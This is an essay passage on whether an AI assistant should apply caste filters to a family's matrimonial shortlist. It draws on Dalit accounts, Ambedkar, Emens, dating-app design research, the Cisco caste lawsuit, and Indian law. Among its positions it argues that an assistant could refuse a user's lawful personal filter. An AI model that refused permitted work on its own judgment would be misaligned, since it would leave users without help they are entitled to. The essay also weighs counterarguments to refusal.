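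Dalit writers describe meeting the same attitude in less open forms. Dhanaraj (2021), in *Swipe me left, I'm Dalit*, recalls that her family posted her profile on several matrimonial portals and left out only her caste. Offers came from India and overseas, all with the question "Where are you originally from?", which she took to mean her caste. In Verve's *Notes on Dissonance*, a Dalit woman recalls a man from a matrimonial site telling her that being Dalit was "fine" as long as she didn't show it. He soon said his family insisted he marry within his caste. Another woman, in ThePrint's *Being Dalit on a dating app*, states her caste in her Instagram bio and says that about ten men she had added from dating apps blocked her after learning of it.

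Dhanaraj concludes that choosing a partner is a political act and that people shouldn't play it down as personal preference. The accounts come from a few educated women writing in English, so they are better evidence of what exclusion is like than of how often it happens.

Accepting "no SC" as a filter can insult Dalits even though none of the four Dalit men in Pune will learn that the parents wrote it. Dalits use the same assistants, and any of them can type the request to see what happens. A Dalit user who finds that "no SC" works as smoothly as "no smokers" has reason to think the company sees little difference between the two.

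Bedi objects to dating sites that list race as one more searchable trait, like height or income. The columnist in The Indian Express makes the same complaint about apps that put caste next to profession and hobbies, though she concedes that the apps may only be meeting demand. The argument that these filters are insulting is persuasive against a request to exclude a particular group, but weaker against "our community only", which rejects nobody by name.

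### One answer for millions

An AI company's decision about these filters applies in every household that asks, which makes it more like a rule than a favour. Defenders compare the assistant to a cousin helping one family, but a cousin's shortlist affects only that family, and an aunt may tell them to meet the Dalit engineer the cousin left out. Bedi similarly argues that dating sites shape the terms on which people meet, so their design is a public concern.

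Velivada recounts a 2020 test in which The Sunday Times created a Brahmin profile on Shaadi.com in Britain. The site suggested no Scheduled Caste matches until the reporters changed the preferences to include all castes. Shaadi.com denied that its system had any built-in bias. But if other Brahmin profiles had the same default, that one design choice kept Dalits out of the suggestions for every Brahmin user who didn't change the setting.

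The company is choosing a policy for all such requests at once, which helps answer the objection that one marriage adds almost nothing to caste. But scale also magnifies mistakes, and a misguided policy of refusal would impose one company's view on millions of people, including Dalits who have good reasons to search by caste. The number of users is a reason to take the decision seriously, but it doesn't favour refusal unless the other arguments already do.

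### Which searches the argument rules out

Ambedkar's reasoning applies to more than the high castes. In 1916 he wrote that India's Muslims, Jews, Christians and Parsis were castes with respect to one another, although he believed they had no castes within them. If marrying within a group always excludes others, an assistant should refuse to help a Parsi who wants to marry a Parsi or a Dalit who wants to marry a Dalit.

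Other critics of caste preference accept some exceptions. Wankhede calls dating within the Dalit community "a quiet survival strategy" and wants Dalit-only spaces for it. Bedi concedes that a black person who prefers black partners to challenge racist standards of beauty may be doing nothing unjust. Their views would support a narrower rule, under which the assistant refuses only searches that reinforce social hierarchy.

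The narrower rule is hard to apply. In 2015 Padma Iyer advertised for a groom for her son, a gay rights activist, and wrote "caste no bar (though Iyer preferred)". Many people called her casteist, and she said she had been joking. Waghmore thinks a wish like hers may have more to do with identity than hierarchy, although Iyers are Brahmins and the preference might seem to reinforce rank. Similarly, a family from a middle-ranking jati that wants only its own members excludes Brahmins and Dalits alike.

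To sort such cases, the assistant would have to work out where each jati ranks before every reply, and so rely on the hierarchy it was supposed to weaken. These rankings also vary by region. Ambedkar noted that the Kayasthas of northern India had the same social standing as the Brahmins of the south, while northern Brahmins ranked lower.

An assistant could instead refuse only requests that name a group to leave out, but users could easily get around this by listing the groups they would accept. The Maratha woman's advertisement already listed the castes her family would accept, so it would have excluded Dalits even without the closing formula. An assistant can recognise that a list of five high castes is meant to exclude lower castes, but it can't tell why someone asks for a single caste.

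The case for refusal is therefore strongest for "no SC" and for lists that achieve the same result. Supporters who also want to refuse "our community only" need Ambedkar's broader claim about endogamy, and they must accept that this claim also counts against Parsis and Dalits who make the same request.

### Whether refusing changes who marries whom

The parents in Pune can find the nine profiles by hand in ten minutes. A writer for The Mooknayak watched a friend's family scroll through a matrimonial app and saw them treat education, salary and height as negotiable but never change the caste filter. A refusal from an AI assistant is unlikely to change the mind of a family like that.

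Ambedkar told the Lahore reformers that Hindus observe caste because they are religious, and that the enemy was the scriptures that taught it, not the people who followed them. He called it futile to criticise people for not marrying outside their caste, and compared organised inter-caste marriages to forced feeding. He thought his own remedy close to impossible while belief in those scriptures lasted.

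One objection to refusing is that it is pointless, because others will sort by caste anyway. Critics who call matrimonial sites complicit would reply that this doesn't excuse the assistant. Their reply answers the objection only for people who already accept that sorting by caste is wrong.

Bedi's more practical reply is that removing the search by race would make discrimination harder without preventing it. Similarly, a woman who has to read all 40 biodatas may notice a man she would never have seen on a list of nine. The effect is probably small with 40 profiles that mostly state a caste. It could be larger with a thousand profiles, or with the 12 that don't state a caste, which the family can't easily sort without help.

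Ambedkar's warning also affects how an assistant should refuse. A lecture on the evils of caste blames the user, and he thought such blame achieved nothing. An assistant would be closer to his view if it said briefly that it won't sort by caste, then offered to compare all 40 men on work, city, language, diet and anything else that matters to her. Those who favour refusal accept that her parents can still cross out the other 31 names themselves, and probably will.

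## The case for helping while limiting what the assistant adds

Defenders of the filter accept that an assistant shouldn't rank a man lower for his caste unless the user asks it to. A third position turns that concession into a general rule. The woman in Pune may choose by any criterion, and the assistant will apply it. But the company behind the assistant is responsible for whatever the assistant adds, including the criteria it suggests, the defaults it sets, the castes it guesses and the matches it praises.

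Most of the writing behind this position is American and deals with race and disability, so applying it to caste takes some inference.

### The chooser and the intermediary

An intermediary is any person or service, such as a ghatak (matchmaker), a website or an assistant, that stands between someone choosing a spouse and the candidates. Carrying out a request differs from volunteering an idea. A librarian recommends a book by putting it in the window, but not by fetching it for a reader who asks for it.

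An assistant can bring caste into a search in ways the user didn't ask for. It can offer a caste filter to someone who hasn't mentioned caste, or silently drop every profile that leaves the caste field blank. It can guess a man's caste from his surname, or tell a mother that the man from her own jati is the better match.

The liberty argument itself supports limits on what the assistant adds. The woman is free to turn down any man because she would have to live with him, and that reason doesn't apply to the assistant. She can also answer for an instruction she gave, but not for a guess she doesn't know the assistant made.

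The closest Indian statement of this view concerns gender. In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Bumble's Match Recommendations*, Kalra, Varghese and colleagues (2023) studied the dating app's suggestions to users in India. They treat moral agency in such a system as a combination of its algorithms, its design and how people use it. They conclude that the developers, designers and operators have a duty to reduce algorithmic bias.

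### Emens on private choices and public structures

The law professor Elizabeth Emens gives the fullest argument for treating people who choose a partner differently from whoever arranges their choices. In *Intimate Discrimination* (2009), she asks what American law should do about people who choose partners by race, sex or disability. She uses "discrimination" without assuming that it is bad, for both individuals who prefer one group and institutions that affect groups unequally. She argues that the law should not regulate individual preferences, but that the state should reform the institutions.

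Emens leaves individuals alone partly because their reasons are so mixed. A preference for one's own group may express hostility, a wish to preserve a culture, or a worry about how relatives will treat the couple. She is more troubled by someone on a dating site who ticks every box except African American than by someone who seeks a particular group. She is also less troubled by in-group preference among members of a subordinated group, who may want a home that is safe from a hostile world. But she doesn't turn these observations into rules, because outsiders would often misjudge people's motives, and some people might end up with no partner. She compares social disapproval of people's desires to the "conversion therapy" once imposed on gay people.

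Her point about desire is weaker when a family sets a caste rule before anyone has met. An assistant could still misjudge motives, because it knows very little about the family from one line of instructions.

Emens proposes that people question themselves rather than be judged by outsiders. The method comes from American disability law, under which an employer must ask what a job's essential functions are and whether some adjustment would let a disabled applicant perform them. Someone looking for a partner can ask what being her partner requires. If race seems to matter, she can ask whether it is standing in for shared culture or family approval, and whether a different neighbourhood or less need for her parents' approval would remove the difficulty. Emens says that friends can help with these questions but that the person herself decides the answers. An assistant could offer the woman in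 Pune the same help if she asked for it.

Emens then discusses the "accidents" of love. If a man in Ovid, Colorado never meets anyone from Peru, he will never marry a Peruvian. Governments affect these accidents when they decide where people live, which schools they attend and which buildings a wheelchair user can enter. They also affect people's "calculations" about who would make a good match, because public policy helps distribute education and wealth.

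She proposes modest remedies for racial discrimination. She rejects lawsuits by rejected suitors, and she doesn't want the state to promote interracial relationships, even to make up for having once banned them. She thinks it should instead make life easier for existing mixed couples, above all by enforcing the law against housing discrimination. She would also move the question about race off the first line of marriage licence forms, where one Alabama county still had it.

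Emens was writing about the state, but her argument might extend to matrimonial sites, which also influence who meets whom. In a footnote, she recognises that the design of dating sites affects people's choices, but she worries that regulating their search tools would come too close to regulating the choices themselves, and she leaves the question open. Her article therefore supports leaving the woman's filter alone more clearly than it supports controls on the assistant. The case for those controls is that an AI company can't stay out of the matter as a government can, because its assistant has to do something with the 12 profiles that list no caste.

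Emens also sees a benefit in openly stated preferences, which can spare people from approaching someone who would reject them. A newspaper advertisement that says "SC/ST please excuse" at least warns Dalit readers. This benefit is lost when a user types the same preference to an assistant, because the people it excludes never see it.

### How design shapes preference

In *Debiasing Desire*, Hutson, Taft and colleagues (2018) reviewed the features of popular American dating and hookup apps and asked how design might worsen or reduce bias between users. They argue that better design could change whom people meet without taking the decision away from them. In a news article about the paper, Lefkowitz (2018) reports their finding that both race filters and algorithms that pair people of the same race reinforce racial divisions. The researchers recommend that apps let users describe themselves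 by categories other than race and ethnicity, post messages that encourage inclusion, and write algorithms that don't discriminate.

These recommendations assume that an app already affects what its users want. A study of sexual racism quoted in Global Dating Insights' *From Academia* attributes platforms' hesitation to intervene to a "fundamental misapprehension" that desire exists independently of design and culture. A filter can affect desire simply by being present. According to *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms* (2021), a simulation study, a race filter reduces the variety of people a user sees and legitimizes race as a basis for choosing. A menu that lists caste beside height and diet may have a similar effect on a young user who hadn't planned to choose by caste.

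Sen's account of recommendations on Kolkata's matrimonial sites has an American parallel. In *Dating Through the Filters*, Nader argues that recommendation programs are likely to group users by race because people of the same race tend to behave alike on dating platforms.

There is also experimental evidence that design matters. Ma and Gajos, in *Not Just a Preference*, had people choose partners on a simulated dating website. Swiping and match scores led to racially biased choices even among participants who said they hadn't considered race, and changing the order of presentation significantly reduced the bias. This is stronger evidence than a review of features, but a photograph usually reveals less about caste than about race, so the effect may be smaller for caste.

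Hutson (2019) concludes in the Axios article *What dating apps are doing to fight bias* that platforms "cannot remain neutral". One of his examples is DaddyHunt, an app that lets users display a badge showing that they would date someone of any HIV status. The badge gives people more information without restricting their choices. An assistant can't be wholly neutral either, because it has to list someone first.

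### What the rule allows in Pune

If the parents ask for "our community only", the assistant returns the nine matching profiles. It also mentions the 12 that leave community blank, because silently excluding them would be the assistant's own decision. It would give the same help to a Parsi who wants to marry a Parsi or to a Dalit woman who wants only Dalit men. This approach has an advantage over a rule that refuses only searches that reinforce hierarchy, because the assistant doesn't need to work out where any jati ranks.

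The rule also permits "no SC", since the family may choose by any criterion. If the four Dalit men give only their jatis, the assistant can match these to the government's published lists of Scheduled Castes without guessing. But it then rejects the four men by adding its own knowledge to a general instruction. A stricter version of the rule would have it remove only profiles that themselves say "SC" and leave the family to name any other group it wants to avoid.

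Under this approach, the assistant does not guess at caste to sort the 12 profiles that leave it blank, because any guess would be its own addition. The woman can ask the families herself, as the defenders also suggest, and the assistant can draft the message.

When the user asks which of two men would suit the family better, the rule allows the assistant to compare them only on the criteria she has given. If caste is one of these, it can tell her which man meets it, just as it can tell her which man lives in Pune. It shouldn't add that a marriage within the caste will be happier, or count caste under "family fit" when she hasn't said what she means by that. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) cites studies in which people who were told they were a good match acted as if they were, whether or not they were compatible. The assistant should be cautious because its verdict could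 influence a first meeting in the same way.

### Nudging as disguised moralising

People who think the assistant should simply help suspect that the limits are a less open form of refusal. If a company believes that design shapes what users want, and changes its design to weaken a user's caste preference, it is trying to change her mind without telling her. If the assistant openly refused, she could at least argue or go elsewhere.

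Some of the Cornell researchers' proposals invite this complaint. According to the South China Morning Post's *Dating apps can do more to fight racial bias and discrimination*, they want algorithms to give race less weight and help users branch out from what they typically look for. The woman who asked for her own community didn't request that help. *The State of AI Ethics Report* notes that dating algorithms sometimes override preferences users have explicitly stated, and objects to this because those preferences are so personal. The companies' power adds to the worry. The legal scholars Dvoskin and Kadri describe large technology companies as central to the regulation of sexuality, with executives working alongside lawmakers and law enforcement.

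Hutson answers that no design is neutral. That is true, but it doesn't justify nudging people away from caste. If every default influences users, a company should choose its defaults carefully. But a matrimonial site for Brahmins could accept the same premise and tick "Brahmin" by default on every form.

A better answer is for the assistant to stop nudging. Emens expects that policies to encourage interracial relationships would "rankle, rather than persuade", and an assistant can show the same restraint by treating caste like any other criterion. If it tells the woman how many profiles omit height when she filters by height, then telling her about the 12 men who list no caste is ordinary information. But if it suggests a wider search only when she filters by caste, it is moralising, and the defenders are right to object.

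### A courteous filter still excludes

People who think the assistant should refuse object to the help itself, because the four Dalit men disappear from the list whether the assistant proposed the filter or only applied it. Levy and Barocas, who co-wrote *Debiasing Desire*, similarly warn that in online markets generally, users' individual biases may add up to systematic inequities between groups. Their warning appears in an abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Article on Designing Platforms–Like Uber, Airbnb–to Prevent Discrimination*. Hutson also objects to filters themselves. He told Lefkowitz that "serendipity is lost when people are able to filter other people out".

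Limiting what the assistant adds can make little difference, as in the Pune file. Under "our community only", handling blank entries carefully keeps at most 12 men in the results. The family's request itself excludes another 19, including all four Dalits. The sociologist Celeste Curington makes a similar point about race in a Boston University interview, *Online Dating Creates New Forms of Digital Racism*. She says that opportunity isn't the central issue in online dating, and that white women in particular actively reinforce racial divisions there. If caste works the same way, a rule about what the assistant adds won't prevent most of the exclusion.

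Supporters of the rule can reply that removing filters has drawbacks. According to the simulation study, it can make it harder for people to find the partners they want. Those people would include a Dalit woman screening for her own safety. A family that one assistant turns away might also choose another that guesses castes as well as filtering by them. *The rise of online dating and heterogamous marriages* (2026), a study of mixed marriages in the United States, points out that Tinder offers only basic filters while Hinge offers detailed ones, and that users may pick a platform to suit their preferences. An assistant that applies the filter keeps the family as a user and can at least avoid adding caste to its other answers. No one has shown that families switch between AI assistants for this reason.

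Supporters can also say that the rule was only about responsibility, and that the family is responsible for the filter. This is less convincing for a "no SC" filter. The librarian who fetches a book takes nothing away from anyone, but an assistant that knowingly removes four men because they are Dalit helps exclude them, even if the family asked it to.

This objection is harder for supporters to answer than the charge of moralising, which they can meet by dropping the nudges. For "our community only", its force depends on whether such filters strengthen endogamy. For "no SC", supporters must either apply the filter and accept a share of the responsibility, or refuse it. The distinction between chooser and intermediary gives them no reason to refuse, so they would have to borrow one from the case for refusal.

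## The Cisco lawsuit, SB 403 and caste in United States law

One possible reason for refusing a "no SC" filter is that the law already forbids discrimination by caste. Whether American law does so has been disputed since 2020, when California sued the technology company Cisco over its treatment of a Dalit engineer. A university policy, a city ordinance, a state bill and two constitutional challenges followed. All of them concern work, education, housing or public services rather than the choice of a spouse, so they bear only indirectly on a matrimonial filter.

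### The engineer's complaint

Cisco hired the engineer, whom the court papers call John Doe, in September 2015. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Department of Fair Employment and Housing v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2022), he told the agency that enforces California's employment discrimination law that two supervisors had disparaged him and denied him opportunities because he came from the lowest caste and they came from the highest. He also said that Cisco retaliated when he complained. The agency, now called the Civil Rights Department, investigated, decided that the complaint had merit and failed to settle it informally.

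On 30 June 2020 the California Department of Fair Employment and Housing sued Cisco and the two supervisors, Sundar Iyer and Ramana Kompella, in federal court. Its announcement, *DFEH Sues Cisco Systems, Inc. And Former Managers For Caste-Based Discrimination* (2020), alleged that the engineer had to accept the lowest place in a team of higher-caste colleagues, with less pay and fewer opportunities. Scroll.in's *California sues tech giant Cisco over alleged caste discrimination against Indian-American employee* adds that Cisco allegedly refused him a raise and twice denied him promotion. The department says that after he objected, his supervisors reduced his role, isolated him and gave him tasks he could not complete.

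The department had to bring its case under laws that don't mention caste. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. California's Fair Employment and Housing Act also covers ancestry. The department claimed that Cisco had mistreated the engineer because of his religion, ancestry, national origin or ethnicity, and race or colour. Firstpost reports that the federal complaint also described him as darker-skinned than non-Dalit Indians, which helped connect caste with colour. Bloomberg Law's *Caste Bias Lawsuit Against Cisco Tests Rare Workplace Claim* (2020) called the case a chance for a federal court to decide whether existing employment protections ban caste discrimination.

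On 16 October 2020 the department moved the case to state court, filing a new suit in Santa Clara County under the California act. The Wire reported the following year that Cisco had asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the act protects neither caste nor ethnicity.

### Arbitration and anonymity

Two procedural disputes then went to the Court of Appeal, which decided both in August 2022. One was about arbitration. When Doe took the job, Cisco required him to agree that a private arbitrator, not a court, would settle any dispute between them. Cisco argued that this agreement also bound the department, because the department was only acting for him.

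The court disagreed, because an arbitration agreement normally binds only those who consent to it, and the department never had. The department also wasn't merely Doe's representative, since it decides for itself whether to sue and can seek remedies that an employee can't, such as training for a company's whole workforce. Here it sought both compensation for Doe and an order requiring Cisco to adopt policies against discrimination.

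The other dispute was over whether to keep Doe's name secret. The department wanted to, partly because naming him could endanger his family in India, but the trial judge refused. In *Department of Fair Employment and Housing v. Superior Court* (2022), the Court of Appeal sent the question back to the trial court. The California Civil Rights Department (2022) explains that the trial court should have considered the risk to relatives wherever they live.

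Daily Journal's *Plaintiff's ID should be secret because of caste, state argues* (2022) notes that people identify someone's caste by name, ancestral occupation or birthplace. Publishing the engineer's name could therefore have exposed relatives who share it. An assistant that guesses a man's caste from his surname uses the same kind of information, although the danger to him will usually be smaller.

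### The case against the company

In April 2023 the department dropped its claims against Iyer and Kompella but kept suing Cisco. Bharath (2023), in *Caste discrimination case against two Cisco engineers is dismissed*, reports reactions from both sides. Suhag Shukla, head of the Hindu American Foundation, called the dismissal a vindication for those who object to the state blaming people because of their religion or ethnicity. She said the two men had endured almost three years of investigations and online abuse. Thenmozhi Soundararajan of Equality Labs, a Dalit-led advocacy group, said the dismissal changed nothing and the case had encouraged other Dalits to come forward. Because the department withdrew the claims voluntarily, no court decided whether the two men had discriminated against anyone.

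The department's complaint originally described caste as "a strict Hindu social and religious hierarchy". In December 2023 the department asked permission to amend it. A supporting statement, Vuong's *Declaration of Rumduol Vuong* (2023), listed the trial date as "TBD". Daily Journal's *Hindu group pauses religious bias claim against state* (2024) reports that the judge agreed to remove mentions of Hinduism.

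The two sides also disagreed over how much evidence Cisco should hand over. Karthikeyan Shanmugam, a campaigner against caste discrimination, writes in The Wire that the department asked for Cisco's internal messages since 2012 containing words such as "Dalit" and "brahmin". Its 21 search terms matched 348,000 documents, and Cisco said reviewing them would cost $1.45 million. In November 2024, by his account, the court narrowed the search and ordered Cisco to hand over the results.

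The case was still pending in July 2025, and in April 2026 the Hindu American Foundation described the department's complaint as active. The allegations had apparently not gone to trial nearly six years after the first filing. The Cisco case is good evidence that California's civil rights agency thinks existing law covers caste, but it doesn't show that Cisco broke that law or that the courts will finally accept the agency's reading.

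### Seattle and SB 403

Lawmakers could remove the doubt by naming caste in the law. Seattle did so in February 2023 and became the first American city to ban caste discrimination. Scroll.in reports that dozens of universities, including Harvard and Brown, have also added caste to their policies.

A month after Seattle's vote, California state senator Aisha Wahab proposed SB 403, which would have made California the first state to ban caste discrimination. The bill defined caste as part of ancestry, which California law already protected. This definition treats caste as inherited, whatever a person believes, so it can protect Christian and Muslim Dalits as well as Hindu ones. It also makes the change look like a modest clarification of existing law.

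Hindus disagreed about whether a law was needed. Bharath reports that Hindus for Human Rights and Hindus for Caste Equity wanted explicit protection in housing, education and the technology industry. The Hindu American Foundation and the Coalition of Hindus of North America opposed such laws. They argued that officials would enforce them mainly against Hindus and Indian Americans, because Americans associate caste with those groups. They also said there was no clear evidence of caste discrimination in the United States, and that the existing ban on national-origin discrimination would cover any that occurred.

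There is limited evidence of caste discrimination in American workplaces. When the department announced its first suit, it cited a 2018 survey in which 67% of Dalits reported unfair treatment at work in the United States. That figure reflects respondents' own perceptions, so it can't establish how often employers discriminate. Shanmugam cites a 2024 Carnegie Endowment survey in which 77% of Indian Americans supported new laws against caste discrimination. The opposition of two large Hindu organisations to SB 403 was therefore a poor guide to Indian American opinion in general.

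Both houses of the legislature passed SB 403, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it later in 2023. According to Scroll.in, he argued that existing laws already covered caste discrimination. Opponents of the bill had made a similar argument, but his reasoning helped them less than the veto might suggest, because he accepted that caste discrimination is already illegal in California. Cisco had argued the opposite in court. A governor's view of a statute doesn't bind judges, so the department still has to persuade them that words such as "ancestry" include caste.

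### *Kumar v. Koester*

Opponents also challenged official uses of the word "caste" as unconstitutional. In January 2022 California State University, a public university system, added the word to a policy on discrimination and harassment. The policy bans discrimination based on race or ethnicity, "including color, caste, or ancestry", but doesn't define caste or mention Hinduism.

Two of the university's professors, Sunil Kumar and Praveen Sinha, sued. Both are Hindus of Indian descent. They argued that the word "caste" was too vague for anyone to know what the policy forbade. They also argued that it discouraged them from practising their religion and amounted to official disapproval of Hinduism by implying that Hindus believe in a caste system. They said they abhorred caste discrimination and that it had no place in their faith.

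In *Kumar v. Koester* (2025), Judge Richard Tallman rejected the appeal on 12 March for a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers California. The panel held that the professors lacked *standing*, which in federal court requires that the person suing has suffered, or is about to suffer, a real injury that a court could put right. The professors had no intention of discriminating by caste, so a ban on doing so seemed unlikely to injure them.

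Kumar argued that someone might mistake ordinary religious practice for discrimination. He testified that he feared a complaint if he celebrated a festival, and that he no longer talked about texts such as the Bhagavad Gita. The panel found this fear too speculative, since the policy also protects employees from religious discrimination. Sinha acknowledged that the policy had not affected his religious practice. On the claim of official disapproval, the panel accepted the trial judge's finding that the policy showed no hostility to Hinduism.

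The Ninth Circuit never decided whether the policy is constitutional, as the Hindu American Foundation stresses in *Ninth Circuit dismisses caste discrimination appeal on procedural grounds* and the law firm Meyers Nave also notes in its summary, *Ninth Circuit Rules on Caste as a Protected Class*. The panel ordered dismissal without prejudice, so someone who can show an injury could still sue.

But the opinion does describe caste hierarchies as existing in many religions and societies, and it notes that both sides accepted that caste affects Christians, Buddhists, Sikhs and Muslims as well as Hindus. It also refers to documented incidents of caste discrimination in the United States. These findings make it harder to argue that any rule against caste discrimination must be a rule about Hinduism.

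### The Hindu American Foundation's suit

The Foundation had a stronger complaint about the Cisco case, because in that case the state had described caste as Hindu. In September 2022 the Foundation sued Kevin Kish, the director of the Civil Rights Department, in federal court. It argued that a government has no right to define a religion, especially in a way that contradicts what most of its followers believe. It also warned that employers who heard caste described as a Hindu doctrine would become suspicious of Hindu applicants.

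A judge dismissed the first version in August 2023. A year later the Foundation filed another with eight individuals, including Iyer and Kompella. They claimed violations of religious freedom, due process and equal protection, and asked the court to stop the department from treating a caste system as part of Hinduism.

On 18 July 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the second amended complaint brought by the two former managers, Iyer and Kompella (*Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Second Amended Complaint*, 2025). Judge Dale Drozd relied on *Younger* abstention, a rule that generally keeps federal courts from interfering in a state's enforcement cases. Iyer and Kompella were no longer defendants in the Cisco case, but they wanted a ruling that the state had violated their rights by bringing it. Such a ruling would in effect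 have stopped the state's case.

The other six individuals lacked standing for much the same reason as the professors. They had learned of the Cisco case by reading or talking about it, and none of them planned to do anything that the department might punish. Drozd quoted *Kumar* and added that the six could hardly claim a conflict with their religion while saying that it rejects caste discrimination. The Foundation also lacked standing. It pointed to its 815 donors and 5,000 subscribers, but Drozd didn't accept that this entitled it to sue on behalf of Hindu Americans across the country.

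Shanmugam told Scroll.in that the decision was a "historic win" and showed that religious freedom can't shield caste discrimination. That overstates the ruling, because Drozd decided who could bring the case, not whether the department had violated the Constitution. The legal blog Religion Clause describes the ruling more accurately in the title of its report, *Challenge To California's Investigation of Caste Discrimination Dismissed on Procedural Grounds* (2025). Mat McDermott, the Foundation's communications director, told Scroll.in that the judge had missed the point, which was that no state may say what Hinduism requires. He also feared that employers would assume Hindus and South Asians are casteist and pass them over.

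The Foundation appealed. Telangana Today's *Hindu American Foundation challenges California caste discrimination approach in US court* (2026) reports that the department argues the dispute is moot because its complaint no longer contains the phrase about a Hindu hierarchy. In *HAF Asks Ninth Circuit* (2026), the Hindu American Foundation replies that the complaint still uses the word "caste" 57 times and claims that Cisco should have prevented caste discrimination within its "South Asian Indian workforce". The Foundation filed its reply brief on 6 April 2026, and the Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet.

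The Foundation was right to object to the department's wording, since many religions have castes. The remaining complaint is harder to uphold, because a case about caste among South Asian employees will mention South Asians, just as a case about sexism in a law firm will mention lawyers. McDermott's fear of suspicion from employers is reasonable, but so far only a prediction.

### From the workplace to the shortlist

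A manager in San Jose who gave an assistant 40 job applications and asked it to remove the Dalits would be asking for help with the kind of conduct that California accuses Cisco of. The woman in Pune is choosing a husband, and none of these laws or policies restricts her choice. The Civil Rights Department says it protects people in employment, housing, public accommodations (businesses and services open to the public) and state-funded programmes. Whether a matchmaking company could count as a public accommodation is a separate question about the company's duties.

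Such rules can be narrow even where people's private lives overlap with an institution. The California State University policy, for example, defines discrimination as an action that substantially harms someone's ability to take part in a university programme or job. A student who won't date a classmate because he is Dalit would not normally meet that definition. But if she repeatedly insulted him over his caste, the university could treat it as harassment.

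The same policy also protects age, gender, marital status, religion and sexual orientation. Nearly everyone who looks for a spouse uses several of these as criteria. If a trait's protected status were enough to make it an unacceptable criterion for choosing a spouse, an assistant would have to refuse to help a woman find an unmarried man of about her own age. An AI company that wants to refuse caste filters therefore needs a reason beyond the fact that anti-discrimination rules mention caste.

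American law also doesn't distinguish between "no SC" and "our community only," the distinction that matters most in the Pune file. An employer that hires only from its owner's jati discriminates by caste just as much as one that excludes Scheduled Castes, so a ban on caste discrimination at work would cover both. Any reason for objecting more to "no SC" therefore has to come from outside these laws.

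These rules and lawsuits are evidence that concern about caste extends beyond AI companies. A state agency, a city and a large university system have all treated caste as a basis for discrimination, and the governor who vetoed SB 403 agreed that existing law forbids such discrimination. Bharath notes that India banned caste discrimination in 1948 and wrote the ban into its constitution in 1950. An assistant can therefore reasonably treat caste as more sensitive than a taste in films.

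If an assistant tells a Hindu user that her religion requires a caste hierarchy, it repeats a claim that many Hindus reject and that California withdrew from its complaint against Cisco. The assistant can explain that a filter excludes Dalits without making any claim about what Hinduism teaches.

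## Whether discrimination law reaches partner choice and matchmaking services

The law in India, Britain and the United States lets the woman in Pune turn a man down because of his caste. A matchmaking company may have less freedom, because it sells a service to the public and Dalits are among its customers. Much depends on whether the company supplies a caste filter for customers to use if they choose, or ranks and recommends people by caste without being asked. As of October 2026, no court in the three countries seems to have ruled on either practice, so the closest guidance comes from constitutional provisions, statutes and cases about other matters, such as roommates and domestic workers.

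### What Indian law forbids, and whom it binds

Article 15 of the Indian Constitution forbids the state to discriminate against citizens because of caste. This rule doesn't bind private people, so it doesn't restrict a family's choice of son-in-law. Another clause of Article 15 does bind them, and forbids anyone to use caste to keep a citizen out of shops, public restaurants, hotels or places of public entertainment.

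A matrimonial site might count as a shop under Article 15 of the Indian Constitution. In *Indian Medical Association v. Union of India* (2011), a case about admissions to a private medical college, the Supreme Court read "shops" broadly enough to include businesses that offer services. If that reading covers matchmaking, a site that refused to register Dalits would violate Article 15. With a caste filter, Dalits can register on the same terms as everyone else, but some users will never see them, and it is unclear whether that denies them access.

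Article 17 of the Constitution abolishes untouchability and forbids its practice "in any form". It binds everyone, and Parliament has made specific acts of untouchability crimes. Under the Protection of Civil Rights Act of 1955, a trader commits an offence by refusing a Dalit customer, on the ground of untouchability, goods or services that other customers get. Someone who declines to marry a stranger, however, withholds nothing that the stranger had a right to. A critic of "no SC" preferences could argue that refusing to marry Dalits is one of the oldest forms of untouchability. That may be historically right, but a court that accepted the argument would also be treating many Indian parents as offenders.

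The Scheduled Castes and the Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act of 1989 punishes people outside these groups for certain offences against their members, including intentional humiliation in public view and, since a 2015 amendment, social boycott. A private shortlist fits neither offence well. A man who never learns of the list isn't publicly humiliated by it, and the definition of boycott concerns social relations that people would ordinarily maintain, which probably excludes marriage talks between strangers. The act is more relevant if a user asks an assistant to draft a public post insulting Dalits. Newspapers have printed "SC/ST, please excuse", so the authorities seem not to treat even a published exclusion as a crime, though that doesn't prove it is lawful.

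### Permitting endogamy and paying for its opposite

Lata Singh, an adult who had married outside her caste, went to the Supreme Court because her brothers had started a criminal case against her husband and his relatives. In 2006 the Court quashed the case. It held that an adult may marry whomever she likes and told the police to protect such couples. It also said that inter-caste marriages were good for the nation because they would help destroy the caste system.

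Two 2018 judgments tied this freedom more firmly to the Constitution. In *Shafin Jahan*, the case that restored Hadiya's marriage, the Court treated the choice of a spouse as part of the personal liberty that Article 21 protects. In *Shakti Vahini*, a case about "honour" killings and the village councils that encourage them, the Court held that two consenting adults don't need the approval of their family, community or clan to marry.

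All three cases protected people who had married, or wanted to marry, against the wishes of others. But the right is to choose a spouse, so a woman who chooses a man from her own jati exercises it too. A suitor she rejects gains nothing from these judgments. In Pune, they matter mainly because her parents' rule has no legal force against her.

Indian marriage law does not make caste a condition of marrying, so two Hindus of different castes can marry under the Hindu Marriage Act of 1955. Couples of different religions often use the Special Marriage Act of 1954, which requires them to give notice of the wedding. The marriage officer displays the notice, and anyone may object within 30 days. Valid objections concern matters such as a living spouse, age or close kinship, so an objection to caste would fail. But the notice can give hostile relatives a month to find the couple. In 2021 the Allahabad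 High Court held that couples could choose whether the officer published the notice. Anti-conversion laws in several states create further obstacles for interfaith couples.

The government also pays some people to marry across caste. A central scheme that began in 2013 offered ₹2.5 lakh (₹250,000) to couples in which one spouse belonged to a Scheduled Caste and the other did not. Many states have run their own schemes, with different sums. The central scheme paid only for marriages across the "purity line" that Waghmore found in matrimonial advertisements, so a Brahmin who married a Maratha would have received nothing from it.

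India therefore allows people to marry within their caste but subsidises inter-caste marriage. An AI company that refuses to apply a "no SC" filter can cite the subsidy, but it can't truthfully tell the user that Indian law requires the refusal.

### India's advisory to matrimonial sites

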